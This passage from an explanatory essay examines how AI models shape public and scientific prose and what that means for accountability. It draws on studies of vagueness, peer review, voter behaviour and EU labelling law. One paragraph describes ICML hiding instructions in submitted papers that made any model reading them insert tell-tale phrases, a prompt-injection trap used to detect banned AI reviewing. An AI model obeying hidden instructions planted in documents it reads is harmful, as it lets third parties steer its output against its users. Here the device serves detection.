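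The AI notes contained more links to sources than the human notes, with an average of 1.51 per note against 1.23. They were also longer, so they had slightly fewer links per 100 words (about 4.2 against 4.6). The AI notes' sources were more credible on average, scoring 1.66 against 1.53 on a scale from 0 to 2, based on ratings by Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses publishers. These averages leave out links to sites without a rating, which were 42 per cent of the AI notes' links and 62 per cent of the human notes'. People often linked to other posts on X, which has no rating but may be the right source for a correction about a post.

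A link lets readers check a claim, but it doesn't make the claim true. Among users who criticised a note, about the same share called it incorrect whether it was written by a model (24.0 per cent) or a person (22.6 per cent). They were more likely to call the AI notes unnecessary, sometimes because the system had fact-checked a joke. The result comes from one carefully designed system that had to cite sources, so it shows what a model can do with a search tool and strict instructions. Someone who asks a chatbot for a quick statement may get far fewer sources.

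### Being vaguer to avoid being wrong

When a writer is unsure of a detail, a vaguer statement may still be true. In February 2023, Google's chatbot Bard claimed that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system, which was wrong by nearly two decades. It would have been correct to write that the telescope had taken pictures of such planets. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, use this case to introduce a method they call selective abstraction:

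1. The model writes an answer and splits it into single claims.
2. It estimates how likely each claim is to be correct.
3. For every claim below a chosen threshold, it writes a series of vaguer versions and estimates how likely each of those is to be correct.
4. Software picks the most specific version that passes the threshold, or drops the claim if none does.
5. The model joins the surviving claims into a new text.

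To measure how much the new text still tells the reader, Goren and colleagues look at how far each claim narrows down the possibilities. For a claim about a person, the formula is:

information = 1 − log(number of people the claim fits) / log(number of all people)

Wikidata, a public database, lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. A claim scores higher the fewer people it fits, so "born in London" scores 0.39, "born in England" scores 0.28, and a claim that fits everyone scores zero.

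Suppose a model is 60 per cent sure that someone was born in London and 95 per cent sure that the person was born in England, and that both estimates are accurate. Over 100 such people, its options would work out like this:

| Statement | Wrong statements | Information if true | True information on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born in London | 40 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Born in England | 5 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
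| No birthplace given | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a threshold of 90 per cent, the model would write "England". Readers would get far fewer errors and, on average, slightly more true information. If the model's confidence in London were 80 per cent, writing "London" would give readers more true information (0.31) but would be wrong one time in five. Whether the extra information is worth the errors depends on how much harm a wrong birthplace does.

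Goren and colleagues tested selective abstraction with five models on biographies and other factual questions. Averaged over different amounts of retained information, the error rate was 21 per cent lower for biographies and 13 per cent lower for the other questions than when doubtful claims were deleted. When models were instead told to match their level of detail to their confidence as they wrote, the error rate for the same amount of information was 12 percentage points higher for biographies and 10 points higher for the other questions than with selective abstraction.

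The method relies on the model's estimates of its own accuracy, so a wrong detail will stay in the text if the model rates it as likely to be correct. Goren and colleagues do not assume that models are too vague to begin with, and they cite research by Yona and colleagues, who found that models tend to be too specific when they answer factual questions. If so, some AI-written text would be better with fewer details.

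In a council's press release, the figures should come from the engineers, not the model's memory. If the engineers doubt they can finish 40 bridges, they could promise "at least 30 bridges by 31 March 2027". That is less precise but more likely to come true, and just as easy to check. Changing the promise to "significant progress" also reduces the risk of being wrong, but only because hardly any outcome would clearly count as failure. A model given the engineers' figure and asked to improve the wording has no reason to make either change.

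## Would public prose have moved this way without models?

Institutions wrote impersonal, noncommittal prose long before 2022. For *Bankspeak*, Moretti and Pestre (2015) counted words in the World Bank's annual reports from 1946 to 2012. The reports from the first two decades often mentioned ports, railways, cement and cattle. The 1969 report says that a $13 million loan to India will eventually produce enough seed to plant seven million acres, which anyone could later have checked. The 2012 report opens with the statement that the Bank "is making progress both internally and in the field", which is too vague to check.

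Moretti and Pestre counted nominalizations by collecting words ending in "-tion", "-sion" or "-ment" and removing false matches such as "station" by hand. These nouns made up nearly 3 per cent of the words in the early reports and about 4 per cent between 1980 and 2005, compared with an average of 1.3 per cent in academic prose. The Bank could use them to describe events without saying who caused them, as in one report's complaint about "soil erosion, land degradation, deforestation".

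The rise from 3 to 4 per cent understates the change, because the nouns also became more abstract. The most common in the first decade included "irrigation", "construction" and "equipment", which refer to things an inspector could visit. In the last decade they included "management", "implementation" and "assessment". A simple count doesn't capture this difference, which is also a reason to be cautious about the high counts in models' prose.

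The reports also became less specific about when things happened and whether they were finished. Adverbs such as "now" and "recently" fell by more than half between 1946 and 2008, and "-ing" forms that leave an action unfinished rose by about 50 per cent. A paragraph from 1955 might end with new telephone exchanges in Addis Ababa, while one from 2007 ends with the Bank's fund for the poorest countries "moving toward supporting" some strategies, with no result given.

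Some of this follows from the Bank's move from financing dams and railways to advising on policy, since a reform of public management is harder to picture than a dam. Moretti and Pestre also studied only one institution and chose their quotations to make a point. But nominalizations had reached their plateau by 1980, four decades before ChatGPT, so an institution can develop this style without language models.

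### A decline that sped up

Scientific abstracts were also getting harder to read. In *The readability of scientific texts is decreasing over time* (2017), Plavén-Sigray, Matheson and colleagues scored 709,577 abstracts published in 123 journals between 1881 and 2015. Flesch Reading Ease scores fell by about 0.19 points a year. The share of abstracts scoring below zero, which is beyond the level expected of college graduates, rose from 14 per cent in 1960 to 22 per cent in 2015.

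Papers with more authors were harder to read, but readability fell at every team size, so bigger teams can't explain the trend. Jargon explains more of it. Plavén-Sigray and colleagues listed 2,138 words that scientists use whatever their subject, such as "furthermore" and "novel", and found that these words made up a growing share of the text. Greater specialization would explain a rise in technical terms, but not in general words like these. Scientists had probably been picking up a common style from one another for decades.

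Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026), in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, analysed all 14,262 papers they could obtain from CHI, the main conference on human–computer interaction, from 1982 to 2026. The average word stayed at about 5.2 letters until 2020 and then grew to 5.8. Models didn't start this change, because it began in 2021 or 2022 and the 2024 conference was the first whose papers could have been drafted with ChatGPT.

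Models may have accelerated the shift. The typical paper's reading-ease score fell by 4.0 points between 2020 and 2023, from 32.3 to 28.3, and by another 9.7 points between 2023 and 2026. If the earlier rate had continued, the second fall would have been only about two-fifths as large. This estimate is rough because it extends a three-year trend and depends heavily on the 2026 papers, which Kosch and colleagues treat as provisional.

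Other features of CHI papers behaved differently. Hedges barely changed, from 98 per 10,000 words in 1982 to 100 in 2026. Use of the passive fell by almost half. "We" and other references to the authors doubled by 2023 and then dropped by a fifth, a reversal that a long-term trend can't easily explain.

*A Structural Shift in the Readability of Ophthalmology Abstracts in Late 2023* found another reversal. The abstracts had been getting very slightly easier to read until October 2023, when readability began to fall.

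### New topics, new authors, new rules

Some changes in vocabulary reflect changes in what researchers work on. In papers on language technology, for example, *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* found that "embedding" became less common and "prompt" more common. To exclude the effect of topic, Kosch and colleagues used only words such as "of", "while" and "across". Given one CHI paper from 2021–2023 and one from 2024–2026, software using these words would pick the later one 86 per cent of the time. In the same test around 2014, when nothing notable happened, the figure was 58 per cent. Something other than subject matter must therefore have changed between 2021–2023 and 2024–2026.

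*Analyzing Students' Statistics Writing* (Colando, Franke and colleagues, 2026) holds topic and format constant. It compares 1,619 reports from a statistics course at Carnegie Mellon University, where students chose from the same four datasets every semester from 2021 to 2025. The students' style moved closer to that of models, mostly in the first and last fifths of the reports. It also moved closer to that of published statisticians. The course is meant to teach students to write about statistics, so better teaching might have caused some of this change.

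A growing number of authors writing in a second language should have made the average ophthalmology abstract easier to read rather than harder, because abstracts from countries where English is not the native language were originally about 3 points easier than the others. After October 2023, their readability fell by 0.30 points a month, compared with 0.10 for abstracts from native English-speaking countries. So the main change was in how authors in non-native English-speaking countries wrote, and help from a model is a plausible reason.

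Conferences and journals can also change prose by changing their rules. Zamaraeva and colleagues point out that after 2019 the main language-technology conferences began to require or strongly encourage sections on limitations and ethics. Full-length papers from 2026 had 36 per cent more words than those from 2019, but only 14 per cent more when these sections are excluded. Limitations sections are meant for caveats, so the rule would have added qualifications to the average paper even if no author had used a model.

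CHI replaced its page limit with a word limit in 2021, just as the words in its papers began to get longer. Word length grew by about the same amount in short and long papers, so longer papers don't explain the change, but Kosch and colleagues can't rule out some other effect of the new rule. A publisher's rules are less likely to have caused the changes that Hubarava and Ineichen found across preprint collections, because preprints have no common editor.

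### Do people copy models?

People who never use a model may pick up its style from what they read. Morteza Dehghani, a professor at the University of Southern California, told Axios that this is already happening. If he is right, some of the text that researchers attribute to models was written by people who had absorbed the models' vocabulary. Unscripted speech is a good place to test whether this happens, because speakers aren't copying text from a chatbot.

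Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, did so with podcasts, and have since extended their data to April 2026. They transcribed 824,634 episodes that software had classified as spontaneous conversation. To estimate how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT, they used a method called synthetic control:

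1. They took words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids.
2. They weighted these words so that their combined use tracked that of "delve" in the years before ChatGPT.
3. They used the same weighted combination after the release as an estimate of what "delve" would have done anyway.

Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, "delve" appeared in 44 per cent more science and technology podcast episodes than the combination predicted, with a margin of error from 22 to 63 per cent. The excess was 9 per cent in a general sample of podcasts, and in sports podcasts "delve" was slightly less common than predicted. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common than predicted. The researchers repeated the test using 28 false, earlier release dates for ChatGPT and found no such rise.

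A smaller study points the same way. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, compared equal numbers of episodes of 17 podcasts from before and after 2022. Of 20 words associated with models, 14 became more common, while their synonyms split almost evenly between rises and falls. But although the numbers of episodes were equal, Lex Fridman's podcast's share of the words grew from about 21 to 31 per cent, so the word choices of one host and his guests may explain some of the difference.

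Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot had secret instructions to use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the participants described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58 per cent of the time and the other synonym 23 per cent. Only 15 had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

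The researchers chose at random which word each person saw, so the chatbot must have caused the difference. But the experiment tested memory over only a few minutes, and saying "mug" instead of "cup" doesn't make a speaker more or less committed to anything. None of this evidence shows people copying a model's hedges or its tendency to leave out who acts.

### The fall of "delve"

"Delve" rose quickly in scientific writing and then fell almost as quickly. In *Human-LLM Coevolution*, Geng and Trotta (2025) found that it began to decline in arXiv abstracts in April 2024, along with "intricate", "realm" and other words that researchers had just publicly linked to ChatGPT. "Significant", which ChatGPT also overuses but which is too common to arouse suspicion, kept rising. Geng and Trotta conclude that authors were avoiding the words linked to ChatGPT. They argue that a change in the models would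 have shown up later, since OpenAI didn't release GPT-4o until May.

However, Geng and colleagues found that newer models no longer used "delve" and "intricate", and Kosch and colleagues think this is the main reason for the fall at CHI. There, "delve" rose from 0.07 uses per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024, then fell to 0.06 in 2026. "Underscore", just as notorious, kept rising. Kosch and colleagues reason that authors trying to hide their use of AI would have dropped both words, though authors may not have known that both were associated with AI.

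Speech helps to separate the two explanations. If models stop writing "delve", people will stop picking it up from them, and its use in speech should return to normal. But in the general sample of podcasts, it fell to 35 per cent below the level expected without ChatGPT. The simplest explanation is that people had started to avoid it. Avoidance probably started the decline in writing too, and newer models then continued it.

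The decline of a few notorious words is poor evidence that people have gone back to writing without models, because authors can easily avoid those words and keep using a model. When Geng and Trotta told GPT-4o-mini to revise abstracts without using "realm", "pivotal", "intricate" or "showcasing", these words became rarer but didn't disappear. At CHI, reading ease kept falling after "delve" had gone out of use.

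### Comparisons that could separate the causes

Experiments have already established that models change the style of texts they edit. To find out how much of the change in published prose they caused, researchers need comparisons for which the explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | The same author before and after adopting a model | Authors who never adopt one | Places without models |
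|---|---|---|---|
| Models write the text | Style changes on adoption | Little change | Little change |
| People copy what they read | Style changes gradually | Style changes too | Style changes if people read the same texts |
| New authors arrive | No change | No change in any one author | The average changes if new authors arrive there too |
| Publishers change their rules | Style changes with the rules | Same change | Same change under the same rules |
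| A long trend continues | The trend continues | The trend continues | The trend continues |

Liu, He and colleagues (2025) made part of the first comparison in *AI-Assisted Writing is Growing Fastest among Less Established Scientists*. They estimated the model-written share of papers by biomedical scientists who published in both 2021–2022 and 2023–2024. That share rose more among scientists in non-English-speaking countries than among those in English-speaking ones. New authors can't explain the difference, because the study followed the same people across both periods. But the estimate is based on wording, so scientists copying models' wording could account for part of the rise. The study also didn't measure whether the scientists' claims had become vaguer.

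Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, had a suitable design for the second comparison but used it to study productivity and citations. They counted scientists as adopters from the first preprint that their detector flagged, and compared them with similar scientists whose work it never flagged. Adopters then posted about 36 per cent more papers on arXiv than expected without adoption. The same method could show whether authors' style changes when they start using a model. The researchers also found that flagged papers were harder to read than others, but they had trained the detector on GPT-3.5's rewrites, so it may have flagged papers because they used long words.

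*Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* has a similar problem. It found that the recent jump in words such as "enhance" and "demonstrate" was largely or entirely confined to abstracts classed as probably influenced by models. Because the classification used marker words, this isn't good evidence against widespread copying.

A better study would identify adopters from something other than their prose, such as software licences or usage records. Better still, a government department could give a model to half its press officers, chosen at random, and compare how many names, dates and amounts each group's releases contained. Random assignment would control for topics, house rules and long-term trends, because these would affect both groups equally. But if the officers without the model copied their colleagues' style, the comparison would understate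 the model's effect.

Comparing countries with and without models is hard because a ban may not stop people from using them. Kusumegi and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy whose title includes the claim that "ChatGPT is used more for science in countries where it is prohibited". A researcher who wanted to use a country as a model-free comparison would have to measure what people there use.

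## Does accountability suffer?

AI-written text could weaken accountability in three ways. Institutions may make promises that are too vague to check. Nobody may be willing to answer for a promise, even when it can be checked. And polished prose may stop being a sign of careful thought, which would leave readers with less to go on when they decide whom to trust. Each problem can occur without the others. For example, a minister can disown an exact promise, while a press officer can write a vague one, such as "significant progress is expected", without AI and stand by it for years.

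### Do voters punish vagueness?

If voters punished vague candidates, politicians would have good reason to remove vagueness from a model's drafts. Political scientists have studied for half a century whether voters do. None of the research described here looked at model-written text, so it can only suggest the effects of vague statements in general.

In 1972 Kenneth Shepsle treated a vague candidate as a kind of lottery. Tomz and Van Houweling (2009), in *The Electoral Implications of Candidate Ambiguity*, set out the reasoning. A candidate who promises policy p offers a voter the benefit u(p). A vague candidate might pursue any of several policies, so the voter averages over them:

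expected benefit = Σ f(a) × u(a)

Here f(a) is the probability that the candidate would pursue policy a.

Suppose a voter wants the council to repair 40 bridges. One candidate promises 30. Another promises "significant progress", which the voter thinks is equally likely to mean 20 or 40. If the voter's disappointment is the square of the shortfall, it would be 100 (10²) with the precise candidate and 200 on average (half of 20²) with the vague one, so the voter prefers the precise one. A voter who thinks anything short of 40 is worthless would prefer the vague candidate, who at least might deliver 40. But if the first candidate promised 40, neither voter would gain by choosing the vague one.

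Voters may also misjudge the odds. If the cautious voter thinks the vague candidate is more than 75 per cent likely to repair 40 bridges, the vague candidate becomes the better choice for that voter too. Such optimism is plausible because psychologists have found that people overestimate how many others agree with them.

Tomz and Van Houweling asked a nationally representative sample of American adults to choose between candidates whose positions were more or less precise. Real elections are a poor test of how voters respond to vagueness, since politicians tend to be vague with audiences who will tolerate it, and people learn more about candidates they already like. In the experiments, vagueness did not put voters off on average and may have attracted some. When the candidates had no party labels, it appealed to people who were comfortable with risk or unsure of their own views. It was more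 appealing still when the candidates had party labels. People assumed that a vague candidate from their own party agreed with them, but did not assume the worst about a vague candidate from the other party.

A later experiment found less benefit in vagueness. In *Medicare for All, Some, or None*, Simas tested the effect of Kamala Harris's unclear position on healthcare before the 2020 election. The ambiguity gave Harris little or no advantage over two leading Democratic rivals, and among some participants it hurt her against Elizabeth Warren. It also made her less popular relative to Donald Trump. The study covered only one candidate and one issue, but it suggests that vague candidates can lose votes when a rival is clear.

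Voters who dislike vagueness may still be unable to get rid of it. Aragonès and Neeman (1996), in *Strategic Ambiguity in Electoral Competition*, modelled two candidates who choose an ideology and then how vague to be. They found that both candidates can remain vague even though voters would prefer clarity, which leaves voters with no precise candidate to switch to. Page (1976), in *The Theory of Political Ambiguity*, objected that the lottery theory's predictions are weak and that it can explain only some kinds of ambiguity.

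Voters can also ignore the words and judge a government by its results. Alesina and Cukierman (1987), in *The Politics of Ambiguity*, analysed a governing party that wants to be re-elected but also has policies of its own. Voters see an outcome z, which is the party's policy x plus a random disturbance u, and use it to forecast what the party would do next:

z = x + u

forecast = f + d × z

Voters infer a party's preferences partly from outcomes, so the party has a reason to govern more moderately than it would like. This incentive exists only if voters can't see exactly what the party wants. Alesina and Cukierman show that such a party will often choose procedures that leave voters unsure of its preferences, even if it could make them clear.

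The ambiguity in this theory comes from how a government acts rather than how it writes. Writing "repairs have been progressed" in a press release adds to that ambiguity only if residents have no other way to find out what the council did. The wording matters much less if they can count the repaired bridges themselves.

### Promises that drop out of the record

A more basic problem is that researchers can only check whether parties keep specific promises. Robert Thomson and colleagues examined more than 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in 12 countries, and counted only those specific enough for someone to tell whether the party had kept them. Such a count leaves out vague promises, so a party can improve its record by making more of them.

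Suppose a party makes 50 testable pledges and keeps 30, a record of 60 per cent. If it had replaced ten of the 20 broken pledges with promises of "significant progress", it would have kept 30 out of 40 testable pledges, or 75 per cent, without doing anything more. A newspaper that tracks election promises would mislead readers in the same way unless it also reported how many promises were too vague to judge.

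Investors do respond to specific wording. Hope, Hu and Lu, who devised the specificity ratio, found that share prices reacted more strongly to annual reports with more specific descriptions of risk. An investor can make money by reading closely, but a voter who reads a manifesto closely will almost never change the result of an election. Vague drafts may therefore hurt companies but not politicians. But those reports also predate ChatGPT, and investors may react differently if they suspect that a model supplied the details.

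### Who answers for the words?

One view is that whoever signs or delivers a text is responsible for it, whether a civil servant or a model wrote the draft. Politicians were delivering speeches written by others long before ChatGPT was released in 2022, and using a speechwriter has never relieved a minister of responsibility for a speech.

Two of the main machine-learning conferences apply this principle to peer review. ICLR requires authors and reviewers to disclose their use of a model and holds them responsible for its output. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules at ICML, which made reviewers fully responsible for their reviews whatever tools they used. ICML barred some reviewers from using models. It let others use them to understand papers and polish their own writing, but not to judge the work.

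ICML also punished people who broke the ban. The organizers hid instructions in the papers telling any model that read them to include two phrases, drawn at random from about 170,000, in its output. They caught 398 reviewers who had also submitted papers, and rejected 497 of those reviewers' submissions. Most offenders probably escaped. The test flagged about 1.5 per cent of reviews written under the ban, but in a later anonymous survey that excluded the people caught, 22.5 per cent of reviewers who said they were under the ban admitted using a model.

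Formal responsibility does less to hold people to account if they don't regard the words as theirs. Kim and colleagues cite research on an "AI ghostwriter" effect, in which people don't consider AI-generated text their own writing but don't credit the AI either. In their own survey, 82.6 per cent of the reviewers who had used a model said they stood behind every substantive claim in their reviews, so about one in six had sent scientists criticism they would not fully defend. One respondent said they did not feel they fully owned a review, and another said the model had sometimes changed their final judgment.

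The survey did not ask this question of reviewers who had worked without a model, some of whom must also have made claims they would not defend, so it is hard to know how much of this to blame on models. Most of the model users (68.6 per cent) said their sense of ownership had not changed, and more reported an increase (20.3 per cent) than a decrease (11.1 per cent). A minister also has more reason than a reviewer to read the draft, since the public knows who made a ministerial statement, while authors normally don't learn who reviewed their paper.

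### What should politicians disclose?

The Inter-Parliamentary Union, an organization of national parliaments, advises parliaments to "label AI-assisted documents, specifying the tool and version used". Suvanto and colleagues quote this advice and British government guidance that officials should signpost AI-generated content clearly and label it where possible. Both are recommendations, and the researchers write that politicians rarely disclose their use of AI. Newspapers also seldom disclose their use of it.

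Voters have some reservations about politicians using AI. Suvanto and colleagues cite a study in which nearly half of British respondents did not support parliamentarians using AI assistants. But that study was about parliamentary decision-making, which goes well beyond drafting, and some of those respondents may have had no opinion. A Swedish survey found concern about AI-generated misinformation in elections, which is a separate issue. Neither result shows that voters would object to an MP polishing a speech with ChatGPT, or that they would trust the speech more if it were labelled as AI-assisted.

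Allen proposes that each member of the Welsh parliament publish a statement of how their office uses AI, alongside the register of interests, and update it every few months. One office might use models only for research, another for editing, and another for everything. This would be more useful than labeling text with the name and version of a model, because voters would learn little from a label about who decided what to promise. Readers could not tell from the statement who wrote a particular sentence, but if the statement were false, opponents and reporters would have something definite to challenge.

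### European law and the editor's exemption

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act legally requires organizations to label AI-generated or AI-altered text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). The law firm Cobalt notes that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July, postponed some of the Act's other deadlines but not this one.

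The subjects covered are broad, and include politics, public services, health and business. But publishers don't need a label if they meet both of these conditions:

- a person with relevant knowledge has reviewed the substance of the text, or an editor with the power to change or reject it has exercised control over the substance;
- a person or organization holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

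The European Commission says the review must include checking the facts, and that correcting spelling or approving a text at a glance is not enough. Publishers should also make it easy to find out who holds editorial responsibility and how to contact them. The exemption no longer applies if a model makes substantive changes after the editor has signed off.

Suppose an Irish council uses a model to write a press release promising to repair 40 bridges. The release needs no label if an official who knows about the repairs checks it and the council takes responsibility for it. It does need a label if a press officer only corrects the grammar. A model-written letter to one resident needs no label with either kind of check, because the council has not published it.

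The council can't avoid the duty by blaming the press officer. The European Commission explains in a separate set of answers about the rules that an organization remains responsible for labelling when its employees or freelancers use the AI system on its behalf. The maximum fine for breaking the rule is €15 million or, for a company, 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover if that is more. For smaller companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts.

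The exemption fits the speechwriter argument well, since it allows a model to draft the text as long as a person checks it and someone takes responsibility for it. Its weakness is that readers can't tell whether an unlabelled release had a thorough review, a careless one or none. Only an investigation could establish that. The duty is also too new for anyone to know how often publishers will claim the exemption without qualifying for it.

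The law does very little about vagueness. An official who fact-checks "significant progress is expected" will probably find nothing false in it. A statement as empty as "Repairs will be progressed" might even escape the labelling duty, because the Commission says that short texts which don't materially communicate knowledge, opinions or facts do not inform the public.

### When careful writing stops showing care

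Readers often judge how much thought went into a text by how well written it is. Suppose half of all reviewers read papers carefully, and 90 per cent of the careful ones write a detailed review, compared with 20 per cent of the careless ones. A scientist who receives a detailed review can then be 82 per cent sure that the reviewer was careful (0.45/0.55). If careless reviewers use an AI model to write detailed reviews as often as the careful ones, the figure falls to 50 per cent. The scientist can then no longer use the detail to judge whether the reviewer was careful, even if every review reads well.

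Peer review offers some evidence that this is happening. In *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, Emi (2025) ran his company's detector on reviews for the 2026 ICLR conference. It classified 15,899 reviews as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half of all the reviews. It classified none of the 2022 reviews as fully AI-generated, so few of the flags are likely to come from purely human writing. Some may come from human-written reviews that a model polished, since Kim and colleagues cite a test in which detectors often labelled such reviews as model-written.

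Emi found that AI reviews were longer and gave higher scores, and concluded that reviewers were leaving both their judgment and their wording to AI. But the scores might have been higher because the AI reviews covered better papers. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* controls for this by comparing about 9,000 pairs of ICLR reviews, each with one human-written and one AI-generated review of the same paper. The average score was 4.13 in the human reviews and 4.43 in the AI ones. The abstract describes the AI scores as "a full point higher", but these averages differ by only 0.3.

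Human and AI reviews also differed in emphasis. Human reviewers were 32 per cent more likely to mention clarity as a strength and 58 per cent more likely to mention it as a weakness. They were also 32 per cent more likely to comment on whether the research was relevant. The AI reviews were more than twice as likely to discuss whether others could repeat the work, and 84 per cent more likely to discuss whether a method would work at a larger scale.

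Authors whose reviewers seldom complain about clarity have less reason to write clearly. AI reviewers may also reward unnecessary qualifications, as the experiments on defensive writing suggested. However, GPT-4o sorted the comments into categories. Reproducibility also matters, because a reviewer who asks how to repeat an experiment is asking for the details that make a claim checkable.

Comparing reviews of the same paper also can't rule out differences between the reviewers. People who let a model write their review may already be less experienced, more rushed or more generous. A randomized experiment can avoid this problem, and Kim and colleagues ran two at ICML. One covered 16,877 papers whose authors allowed reviewers to make limited use of models, and randomly moved a tenth of them to reviewers who were barred from using models. The conference accepted 27.0 per cent of the papers under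 the ban and 26.5 per cent of the rest, and the average scores were almost identical.

In the other experiment, they randomly assigned the reviewers themselves to a policy, then compared reviews of the same 940 papers. Letting reviewers use a model changed the average score by 0.002 points on a scale from 1 to 6, with a margin of error from −0.067 to +0.071.

These results are reassuring about limited use, but they are weak evidence about reviews that a model writes from start to finish, because many reviewers ignored the ban. Pangram classified 48.2 per cent of a sample of reviews by the banned group as human-written, and 35.4 per cent of those by the group with permission, so the policy changed how only about 13 in every 100 reviews were written. If AI involvement raised a score by 0.3 points, as the ICLR comparison suggests, giving permission would have raised the average by only about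 0.04 (0.3 × 0.128). That is well within the margin of error, even before allowing for any difference between the two conferences' scoring scales.

The ICML experiment also shows how easily readers can mistake polish for quality. Reviews of papers under the permissive policy were about 7 per cent longer, and the senior scientists who oversaw them rated them slightly higher. Adjusting for length halved the difference in ratings. Kim and colleagues also cite an experiment at the NeurIPS conference in 2022, in which evaluators gave higher ratings to reviews that had been lengthened without adding useful information. Readers therefore mistook length for effort even before models made long text so easy to produce.

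The economist Alex Imas, whose argument Emi summarizes, points out that checking whether an AI review is good takes as much work as reviewing the paper. An MP who receives 500 emails a week has the same problem. A long, well-argued letter used to suggest that a constituent cared enough to spend an evening on it. The MP can no longer tell that from the prose, and may ignore people who did spend the evening.

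### Models for people who ask questions

Models can also help people hold institutions to account. Minkyu Shin, Jin Kim and Jiwoong Shin studied more than a million complaints to the American consumer finance regulator. People whose complaints showed signs of model use were more likely to get relief from the company, such as a refund. These people may have differed in other ways from those who wrote unaided, but the researchers' controlled experiments also suggested that models make complaints clearer and more persuasive.

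This is direct evidence that models help people put their case. Some of the advantage may disappear as more people use models, if companies took a well-written complaint as a sign that the customer was likely to persist. The benefit of explaining the problem clearly should last, because a company can deal with a complaint more easily when it includes the date, the amount and other relevant facts.

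Models can also help people read long documents. The accounting researchers Alex Kim, Maximilian Muhn and Valeri Nikolaev had ChatGPT summarize long company disclosures. The summaries were much shorter than the originals, and their tone better explained the stock market's reaction, which suggests the model had removed padding that obscured the news. A reporter or councillor with an hour to read a 200-page report could benefit in the same way, but would need to check important claims against the original, because models often broaden conclusions when they summarize.

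Even in peer review, models can improve scrutiny. At ICLR in 2025, some reviewers received automated feedback on their drafts, and 27 per cent of them revised their reviews. According to Kim and colleagues, the revised reviews were longer, and judges who did not know which versions they were reading found them more informative. Human reviewers can miss flaws too. In another conference experiment that Kim and colleagues describe, only one of 79 human reviews mentioned a flaw that the researchers had planted in a paper, while GPT-4 could find certain flaws.

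A model's usefulness for checking public statements depends on what the institution has put on the record. A model can find "40 bridges by 31 March 2027" on page 160 of a council's annual report and compare it with what the council promised the year before. If the council promised only "significant progress", the model can't find a number, but it can help a resident write to the council and ask for one.
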